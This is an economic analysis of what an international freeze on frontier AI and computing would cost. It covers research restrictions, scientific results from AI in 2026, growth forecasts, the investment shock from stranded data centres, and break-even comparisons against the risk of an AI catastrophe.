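The research restrictions would affect scientists more directly. Under the MIRI agreement, the office that ruled on borderline projects would also sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research if they let the office monitor it, but "banned" research would have to stop. Member countries could not fund, publish, supervise or teach anything in the banned class, so some material in today's graduate machine learning courses might become illegal to teach.

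The ban is mainly aimed at work that few people do. Top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to build a frontier model. The restrictions on chips could affect more people. The main hardware companies employ about a million, though perhaps only a few thousand of them do crucial research. Between a few million and tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, but most of them apply existing methods to other work, and the ban would hardly affect them.

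The benefits of this research to other fields are much harder to count. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve machine translation, and biologists later used the design for protein models such as ESM3. The ban would probably cover a similar advance today, even if its inventor only wanted to study proteins. But one famous example doesn't show how often AI designs become useful in other fields, and machine-learning researchers have produced many that nobody outside AI has used.

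The draft restricts distributed computing more narrowly, covering only methods for training AI across scattered sites. But the same techniques are useful for other distributed calculations, because anyone who spreads a large calculation over distant computers wants to send less data between them and keep going when one fails.

Scher and colleagues also want to be able to extend the ban to other approaches to AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Two of their examples, brain-inspired AI and connectomics (the mapping of connections between nerve cells), would bring neuroscience under the ban. The draft doesn't currently restrict connectomics. Neuroscientists make these maps partly to learn how brains work and what goes wrong in disease, so restricting connectomics could slow medical research unrelated to AI.

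The draft doesn't mention mathematics either, but its definition of frontier methods includes optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Optimization is a large branch of mathematics that engineers and airlines also use. A mathematician might prove a result about faster optimization and learn only later that it made AI training cheaper. The draft requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain such accidental discoveries, so the mathematician would have to hand over the result instead of publishing it.

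Researchers who lose one field can move to another, which would offset part of the loss. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects. Machine-learning specialists would probably find other work more easily, since biologists and climate scientists need people who can program and handle large datasets.

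### Forecasts and drugs from narrow AI

Two of the most useful recent results came from narrow systems, which most freeze proposals would try to spare. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts storms three days ahead as accurately, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead. Through early September 2026, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the official American ones, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

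The other result is rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. In September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before a drug can win approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if all goes well. A freeze would not delay this drug, because the remaining work is testing it on patients.

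Both kinds of work are close to applications that the MIRI draft encourages, such as climate modelling and drug discovery. Neither system resembles a general-purpose model, though larger training runs might need approval.

DeepMind's hurricane model is also evidence that better methods can replace faster computers. Each extra day of warning takes about 15 to 60 times as much computing, or roughly six to ten years of growth in computing power, according to the lines fitted to NOAA's temperature forecasts. The hurricane model provided an extra day by learning from data. The comparison is loose, because one forecast is of temperatures and the other is of storm paths, but the gain is about as large as what forecasters would lose in a ten-year hardware halt.

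Chess is an older example. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with a supercomputer. But programmers probably couldn't have written that program in 1994, because it came from decades of testing ideas on faster machines. The weather models also depend on earlier computing, since they generally learn from records of past weather that scientists reconstructed with conventional simulations.

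Better methods can make up for stalled hardware only if the freeze allows new methods. Under an AI freeze, forecasters could keep improving models trained on weather data, and might lose little even if their hardware stopped getting faster. A computing freeze would halt progress in both chips and general software methods, leaving forecasters far fewer ways to compensate.

### Proofs and codebreaking by general-purpose models

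The famous mathematical results of 2026 came from general-purpose models, which a freeze would affect much more. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, among the best-known open questions in mathematics (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026).

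Computer scientists had a similar surprise in October, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also posted its own refutation. Its model found the central algorithm with no human input.

In cryptography, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years, but *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

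Whether a freeze would have prevented these results depends mostly on its date. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described AI as producing some results good enough for professional journals, but no single world-beating breakthrough. The Navier–Stokes solution came five months later. If governments had signed the MIRI agreement when it appeared in November 2025, mathematicians would have kept the models they had then and might have learned to get more out of them, but the larger results would probably not have come this year.

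| Result | Kind of system | If the freeze began in November 2025 | If the freeze began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasts | Narrow | Probably permitted, perhaps with approval | Permitted |
| Rentosertib | Narrow | Permitted | Permitted |
| Navier–Stokes solution | General-purpose | Probably prevented | Permitted unless inference controls apply |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | General-purpose | Probably prevented | Permitted unless inference controls apply |
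| Attack on HAWK | General-purpose | Probably prevented | Permitted unless inference controls apply |

Limits on training would do little to stop existing models from doing more of this work. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours with thousands of AI agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text, according to 홍 (2026), in *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*. Suppose the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight. The whole run then took

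(1.3 × 10^11) × 2 × (10^11) = 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about a fortieth of the compute that the agreement allows for training a model. At full speed, 16 H100s could supply it in under three weeks, but chips run well below full speed when they generate text, so it might take months. A monitored data centre could supply it in days. The real figures could differ several-fold depending on the model's size, but they would have to be far higher before chip supply became the obstacle.

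Controls on inference are a more serious threat to this kind of science. A model that can find a new algorithm for a logic problem without human help may also find a better algorithm for training AI, and inspectors could have trouble telling the two projects apart. Governments would therefore be most inclined to restrict the general-purpose models that are most useful to scientists. They might allow these models to work only on approved problems or under supervision, which would save some of the benefit but suit planned projects better than open-ended exploration.

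A narrow system might have produced some of the proofs. Developers could train a model only on formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, and that model would pass a rule about training data, as a protein model does. But listing mathematics as a safe subject has the same drawback as listing computer code, because progress in algorithms is partly progress in mathematics.

The AI's share of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had just published related work, also done with AI. Hong reports that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of copying an approach he and his colleagues had spent months developing, while OpenAI denies having had access to his research. If he is right, humans contributed more than the 88 hours suggest, and mathematicians who kept only older models might have reached the solution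 later by themselves.

### How much a solved problem is worth

Many leading mathematicians doubt that a count of solved problems measures scientific progress. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, including himself. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be useful landmarks because solving them required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that companies will damage this process by producing answers ever faster.

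The signatories are not all longstanding critics of AI. Howlett points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Terence Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that understanding matters even to people who only want answers, because without it they seldom ask the question whose answer would help them most. His example of a result without understanding is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is correct, it has had little influence because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it. Benjamin Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that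 theorems were always the residue of mathematical work and never its product.

Other mathematicians think these arguments undervalue the answers. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether humans or AI make the discoveries. He opposes keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working, and notes that many results pursued for their beauty later turned out to be useful. Timothy Nguyen, who works for Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, were already too long for any one person to absorb fully. He writes that many mathematicians may need to work together to interpret what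 an AI produces, as they do with human work.

The medallists are probably right that a list of solved problems overstates what mathematics would lose in a freeze. If mathematicians already have more AI proofs than they can understand, producing them faster would add little for some years. Their objection is much weaker outside pure mathematics. People can leave the coast before a hurricane without knowing how the model predicted its path, and HAWK's designers needed to know that their scheme was weak more than they needed an elegant explanation.

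A freeze might not give the medallists what they want either. According to Cohn, current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which tend to be messy and full of unnecessary calculation. A freeze starting now would leave mathematicians with those models for decades. Developers could still train them to write clearer proofs, but only within the agreement's limits on adapting existing models.

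## What would be lost by halting frontier AI

If frontier AI were halted, the world would forgo the growth that more capable models would have brought, and investments that companies made expecting better AI would suddenly fall in value. The world might also lose some of the benefit of the models it already has. The forgone growth is the hardest of these losses to estimate, and in a freeze lasting decades it would probably be the largest. Past gains from computing are a poor guide to the value of AI that could do most human work, because no earlier computer could.

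### Forecasts from 2.5% to 30% a year

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Some prominent people in the AI industry expect AI to make growth much faster. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of their predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could bring 30% or more. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

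The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think AI's abilities are already exploding and will continue to, but they don't expect output to keep up. Over the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely and 4% to 5% much more reasonable, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They have bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

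They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in that time. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Surveys give much lower numbers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, while standard forecasts are 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Since this includes AI company employees, the double-digit predictions may not be typical even of the industry. In a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts expected only 3.5%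 a year by 2050 even if AI progressed extremely rapidly by 2030. Wolfers (2026), in *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?*, says economists would be thrilled if AI raised growth from 2% to 3%.

The table converts these rates into the share of income that a freeze would forgo, assuming that growth would be 2% without better AI.

| Yearly growth with better AI | Source of the figure | Income forgone after 10 years | After 20 years |
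|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median survey response | 5% | 9% |
| 3% | Wolfers's welcome surprise | 9% | 18% |
| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's range | 22% | 38% |
| 10% | Low end of Amodei's range | 53% | 78% |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 91% | 99% |

These loss estimates are too high for two reasons. Growth would take years to reach the higher rates, and part of it would come from existing models, which most freezes would leave running.

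But growth under a freeze may fall below the 2% baseline. Charles Jones, a growth economist, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) that US growth stayed near 2% through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. One explanation is that new ideas keep getting harder to find, and each great invention arrived in time to stop growth from slowing. If AI is the next such invention, it would keep growth at 2% rather than cause a boom, and growth would fall under a freeze. A fall to 1.5% would leave income about 9% lower after 20 years than growth at 2%.

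### Why unautomated tasks hold growth back

Jones's article in the summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives also gives the main argument against double-digit forecasts. He argues that most production depends on "weak links", tasks that AI can't yet do and that nobody can skip. He finished the article before Anthropic approached him about the job he began there in June.

Suppose a software team needs 20 hours to code each new feature and another 20 to find out what customers want. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a feature takes 22 hours instead of 40, and the team can produce 1.8 times as many. If AI writes the code instantly, a feature takes 20 hours and output doubles. Better coding models can't raise output beyond that unless the team also spends less time finding out what customers want.

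The simplest version of Jones's model works in the same way. It has one task that is easy to automate and one that is hard. Leaving out a constant, output *Y* depends on the amount of each task that gets done:

1/Y = 1/X_easy + 1/X_hard

If the easy task becomes unlimited, its term drops to zero and output equals X_hard. If the easy task made up a share *s* of costs at the start, automating it perfectly multiplies output by

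1 / (1 − s)

The next table applies this formula to different shares. The last column spreads each gain over 30 years, roughly the period Jones considers.

| Share of costs automated | Output multiplied by | Extra growth a year over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 0.07% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 75% | 4 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 8.0% |
| 99% | 100 | 17% |

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, according to a summary of Jones's article by Conversable Economist (2026), so the first row shows that free and unlimited software would add very little. Most of the gain comes at the end, because increasing automation from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten, as much as all the automation up to 90%.

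The formula assumes that businesses can't easily make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Jones sets at 0.5. If it were above 1, unlimited amounts of the easy task could raise output without limit, despite the weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between equipment and labour. This provides some support for a low figure, but it doesn't directly measure how tasks combine.

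Jones and Tonetti also build a fuller model in which automation speeds up research, and research then produces more automation. In an early version of their paper, this feedback raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. A freeze that prevented all of that gain would cost about 4% of income by 2040 and 16% by 2060. In the March 2026 version, growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, but the result shows how abruptly growth could take off once AI removed the last weak links.

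Jones and Tonetti's work on the past is less reassuring about a long freeze. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure depends on estimates of which tasks businesses automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". It also covers automation of every kind, whereas an AI freeze would still let businesses automate tasks with tractors and conventional software. Still, if most growth comes from handing new tasks to machines, a lasting halt to the main technology for doing so could be very expensive, even if the first 15 years cost little.

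### Where the forecasters disagree

Critics of the weak-links argument mostly accept the mathematics but dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Potlogea and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, describe a model that produces surges in growth more easily than they had expected. They note that forecasts range from the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of less than 2% in total over ten years to more than 30% every year.

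Moll and Imas agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard textbook model, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can do the people's jobs as well, this limit disappears and growth can take off. But for that to produce double-digit growth soon, they argue, all of the following would have to be true:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
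- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, instead of on personal care, land and other things that it doesn't.
- Customers have the money to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

This list makes fast growth look less likely than it is, because the conditions aren't independent. An AI that could automate research would probably also be good at finding ways to automate other jobs. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can speed up research that consists mostly of thinking, but weaker evidence that it can speed up research that requires work in the physical world. For example, Insilico's lung drug still has to finish its trials in patients, no matter how quickly AI found it.

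Growth of 4% to 5% seems a reasonable upper range for the next 10 to 15 years, and even that would be a historic change. Nobody can rule out much faster growth after that. Weak links therefore greatly reduce the cost of a five-year pause but do much less to reduce the cost of a fifty-year freeze.

The very large gains in the lower rows of both tables require AI that can do nearly every job, which is AGI by definition. A freeze that exempts narrow AI therefore could not preserve those gains while still blocking AGI. Anyone who counts them as a cost of the freeze also has to assume that people could have built AGI and kept control of it.

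Some of the loss wouldn't appear in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that better health might matter more than extra output, since AI might speed up progress on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and perhaps give people now alive several more decades of healthy life. These gains are speculative, and specialised medical models could provide some of them if the exemptions worked.

### What existing models have added so far

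A freeze that leaves existing models running would preserve the gains they already provide. Those gains are still small in official statistics. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent pickup in American productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Bontadini and colleagues, by contrast, saw software's growing contribution as an early effect of AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) sees signs that AI is raising productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

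AI has advanced further in programming than in any other job, and the results there look like a case of weak links. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise in step with releases, so users may have valued the extra programs less than the old ones.

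Jones's formula gives a rough idea of what better coding models could add. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, then coding made up about 36% of the work of releasing a program. Infinitely fast coding would raise releases by 56% in total, so programmers have already achieved about half the possible gain. This calculation uses coding activity to measure speed, which may overstate the speedup because some of the extra code may be unnecessary. Newer models can also take on testing and design, which would raise the limit.

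More of the benefit is probably still to come. Jones recalls that factory owners needed decades to get the full value of electricity, because they had to rearrange their production lines, and sometimes move their factories, to take advantage of small motors. Businesses could reorganize around AI in a similar way during a freeze, when they would have no better model to wait for.

Two forecasts from 2024 suggest how much these delayed gains might be worth. Acemoglu predicted that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years, for a total gain of less than 1%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted about 0.7 points a year, for a total of about 7%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that the two forecasts used the same formula and differed only in their inputs. Today's models are far more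 capable than those of 2024, so the lower forecast now looks like too low an estimate of what existing models could eventually do.

### If governments also restrict running the models

All of this changes if the freeze also covers inference, which it might if existing models can automate AI research. The cost would depend on the kind of restriction governments chose.

Monitoring large data centres would do little economic harm, because customers could keep using the same models for the same jobs. Banning particular uses would do more. Inspectors looking for AI research would have the most trouble with programming, since code for training a model looks much like other code. Programmers, whom AI has so far helped most, might then lose access to the strongest models or have to wait for approval. Lawyers and call centres would be less affected.

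A limit on the number of chips would instead leave the models legal, but computing prices would rise as more firms learned to use them and demand outgrew supply. Banks could still afford to use AI, but schools and small firms might not. The MIRI agreement allows for a cap on yearly chip output, so this could happen even without restrictions on how people use the models.

Switching the strongest models off would cost the most. After ten years, the economy would lose roughly the 1% to 7% in the 2024 forecasts, or more if today's models are worth more than those forecasts assumed. There would also be an immediate cost. For example, a company that had replaced its customer service staff with AI would have to hire and train people again, at the same time as its competitors. This immediate cost grows every year as more businesses come to depend on AI, so restricting inference would cost less at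 the start of a freeze than ten years into it.

### The size of the one-time shock

Companies have invested on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Spending on American data centres and the equipment inside them is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to Furman. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimates that investment from 2025 to 2032 will total $10.3 trillion, a larger share of the economy than in the railway, electrification or telecoms booms. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

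A freeze would waste what companies had already built and could no longer use. That loss would be less than $3 trillion, because much of that money is for equipment that nobody has made yet. Companies that cancelled orders would keep the cash, apart from penalties, and their suppliers would lose the sales.

How much the owner of a training campus would lose depends on the rules. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power. Under the MIRI agreement, the owner could still use the campus to run existing models. The agreement's ban on better chip designs would also reduce one of the risks Van Nieuwerburgh lists, that newer technology makes the equipment obsolete, so old chips might hold their value well. If governments restricted running existing models too, the owner could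 be left with a building, a power connection and several billion dollars' worth of chips with little legal use.

The way companies pay for data centres could make the shock worse. The five companies' capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their businesses generate. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans. Often a separate firm borrows to build a data centre and repays the loan from a single tenant's rent. If a freeze drove that tenant out of business, the firm could default, leaving its lender with chips while other lenders were trying to sell theirs.

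In November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. As Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread to others. It also considered share prices still stretched on some measures.

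Those prices had already fallen a long way. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors were worried about debt, political opposition to data centres, and whether AI spending would pay off. A binding international freeze would be much worse for them than any of these.

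Two estimates suggest that the effect on the wider economy would be noticeable but manageable. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to calculate how much the AI boom has added to American GDP. Data centre construction has added only about 0.3%, because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Higher share prices, which lead shareholders to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%. These figures cover the extra demand from building data centres and owning AI shares, but not any gain from using AI. If construction fell back and the share gains vanished, the model implies that growth would be lower by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, a slowdown far short of a recession.

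Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute reaches a similar result with a simpler calculation. If shares lost $10 trillion in value, he estimates, consumers would spend about $200 billion less, or 0.65% of GDP. He doubts that this would push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. In 2008, half of the lost wealth was in housing, which affects spending much more than shares do, and he thinks financing is less fragile now. The Bank of England's warning matters most here, because both estimates mainly measure the fall in spending when construction stops and shares drop. They could be far too low if lenders panicked because nobody knew who owed what.

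Imports would protect the United States by shifting some of the damage abroad. If American companies bought fewer chips, factories in Taiwan and South Korea would lose sales, and the shock could be much larger relative to the size of those economies than in the United States.

Some of these losses might happen without a freeze. In a conversation with Krugman, *bubbel trubbel* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein described the AI boom as "probably a bubble", though he expects AI to raise productivity significantly. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that the spending could become history's largest misallocation of capital. If the boom is a bubble, a freeze would bring forward a crash that was coming anyway, and might make it smaller by stopping companies from building more.

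### Whether the money would find other uses

Justin Wolfers thinks governments should be willing to accept the financial losses. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), he says the investment equals only a year or two of GDP growth, and that losses of a few trillion dollars have "too few zeros" to worry about compared with what AI could do for people or to them.

His comparison holds for yearly spending, which at 2.5% to 3.6% of GDP equals between one and two years' growth. It doesn't hold for the total of $10.3 trillion, which is about 30% of a year's American output. But he is right that the financial loss, including the stranded data centres, is small next to the other losses, especially forgone growth. If better AI would have raised growth from 2% to 4.5%, the output forgone in the United States would pass $3 trillion in the third year and keep mounting.

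In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) answers a reader who worried that slowing AI would burst the bubble and wreck the economy. He objects to subtracting data centres from GDP growth as if everything else would stay the same, because the workers, electricity and money that now go into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere.

Furman's figures give this some support. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending fell by 22% on factories and by 13% each on offices and warehouses. The economy was already at full employment, so extra demand from data centres has pushed up interest rates and made other things more expensive to build. Carollo and colleagues also find that data centres have raised memory chip prices. If the boom ended, builders could borrow more cheaply,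 and people buying phones and laptops might pay less. Factory construction may have fallen for other reasons, though, so it is unclear how much of it would return.

The switch would also take time. Electricians who wire data centres could wire hospitals within months. A factory that makes memory for AI chips would need longer to change its products, and some specialised equipment has no other use.

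The opposing argument is that a pause would end AI investment for a long time, even if governments meant it to be short. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and its owner needs years of revenue to pay for it. After one sudden shutdown, investors would demand higher returns or stay away because governments might shut the industry down again. During the pause, engineers would take other jobs and suppliers would close production lines. A five-year pause could therefore delay AI by considerably more than five years.

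This argument is convincing for AI but not for investment in general, since money that avoided data centres would go elsewhere. The damage would depend on how predictable the freeze was. The MIRI agreement has no end date, so an investor could not be sure that a data centre planned today would be legal to use when it opened. Published conditions for lifting the freeze would help, but the main condition is success in alignment research, and a lender could not put a date on that in a contract.

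## Weighing the losses against the risk avoided

A freeze would leave people poorer than they would otherwise be, but it might lower their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. To compare the two, economists put a price on small changes in the risk of death. American government agencies use about $10 million, which they call the value of a statistical life. This figure describes what people pay to avoid small risks, not a sum for which they would give up their lives. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

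By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that this is more than a year's American output per person, which he puts at $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. He also cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

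### Breaking even on a twenty-year freeze

If a freeze lowers the growth rate by *k*, adding up the income losses from the earlier formula over *T* years gives a total, in years of income, of

T − (1 − e^(−kT)) / k

If computing provides 12% of growth, a 20-year halt costs each person about half a year's income. If it provides 33%, the cost is about 1.3 years' income. At $90,000 a year, that is $42,000 to $114,000, without discounting later losses. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the freeze breaks even when it cuts each person's risk of death by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points.

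Income also stays lower after the freeze ends, unless the economy catches up. If it never caught up, the cost to someone with 40 years left to live would roughly triple. The table shows the same calculation for frontier AI, using growth forecasts from the previous section and assuming 2% growth without better AI.

| What the freeze stops | Years of income lost in 20 years | Break-even cut in risk, counting 20 years | Break-even cut in risk, counting 40 years |
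|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, if it provides 12% of growth | 0.5 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Computing, if it provides 33% of growth | 1.3 | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Frontier AI, if growth would be 2.5% | 0.9 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Frontier AI, if growth would be 3% | 1.8 | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Frontier AI, if growth would be 4.5% | 4.1 | 3.7 points | 11 points |
| Frontier AI, if growth would be 10% | 9.7 | 8.7 points | 23 points |

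The blog post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that a pause will become more expensive over time, because AI will eventually drive nearly all growth and stopping it will be like stopping technology itself. The bottom rows of the table show roughly how large that cost could be.

The last two columns show reductions in risk, not levels of risk. If AI were as dangerous when the freeze ended as when it began, governments would have delayed the risk without reducing it.

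The table also counts losing a tenth of a large income as no worse than losing a tenth of a small one. If losses were counted in dollars instead, the loss in the bottom row would be about $3.2 million per person over 20 years, and the break-even cut would be 32 points instead of 8.7. The right figure depends on how much extra money is worth to people who are already rich.

### What extra income is worth

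*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) is mainly about how to weigh these losses against the risk avoided. Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone 10% richer each year it runs but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone, and asks how long people should run it.

Another year of running the AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and brings a probability *δ* of losing everything. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as

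δ × v < g

With a yearly risk of 1%, people should continue until *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If today's consumption is 1, then

v = 6 + ln(c)

so consumption *c* has to rise by a factor of e^4, or about 55, before people should stop. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. At *γ* = 2 the formula becomes

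v = 7c − 1

and *v* reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. People should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even at *γ* = 1, because a 10% gain is then worth less than the risk.

The difference is large because wellbeing has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. At *γ* = 2, life at today's consumption is worth 6 units and life with infinite consumption is worth 7, so unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better. Jones (2025) illustrates this in a set of slides by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

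Jones says he chose the yearly risks of 1% and 2% only for illustration. But his result about diminishing returns doesn't depend on them, and it greatly weakens the economic case against a freeze. If *γ* is 2 or more, even the highest growth forecasts justify only a small chance of extinction. People in poor countries have more to gain from extra income, so they could reasonably accept more risk than Americans.

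### What longer lives are worth

Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. In Jones's second model, the risk is taken once, at the start, and AI can reduce ordinary deaths as well as raise growth to 10%. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, compared with never using the AI.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite consumption | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
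|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth when *γ* is 2 or 3. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year without AI and that people discount the future by another 1% a year. The value of a life is then roughly proportional to 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, that value rises to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A 25% risk of losing the longer life brings its expected value back to 50, so the longer life alone would justify a risk of up to about 25%.

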